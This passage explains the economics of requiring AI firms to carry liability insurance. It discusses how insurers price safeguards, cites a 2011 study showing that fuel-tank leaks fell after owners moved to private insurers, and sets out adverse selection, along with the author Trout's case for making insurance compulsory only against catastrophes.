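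If the company had to insure against the full $5 million and the insurer could recognise the safeguard, buying it would lower the premium by about $25,000, so the company would buy it. If the insurer couldn't recognise the safeguard, the premium would be the same with or without it. Victims would get their money, but the company would have no added reason to be careful.

Leaking fuel tanks provide some evidence. US rules required tank owners to show that they could pay for a clean-up, and many joined state funds that didn't charge more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in a 2011 study, which Trout cites, that costly leaks fell by more than 20% after one state closed its fund and owners turned to private insurers. Those insurers based premiums on things they could check, such as a tank's age and construction.

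Trout expects that a broad insurance requirement for AI firms would work much less well. Insurers would spread their attention over many small policies, compete on price and exclude the worst risks, while the largest companies would self-insure. Trout would therefore make insurance compulsory only for catastrophes.

A requirement to buy insurance would at least stop safer firms from leaving. If the ten firms in the adverse selection example all had to buy, the price would stay at $55,000 and cover all their claims. But the safest firm would pay $55,000 to insure an expected loss of $10,000, and no firm would pay less for becoming safer.
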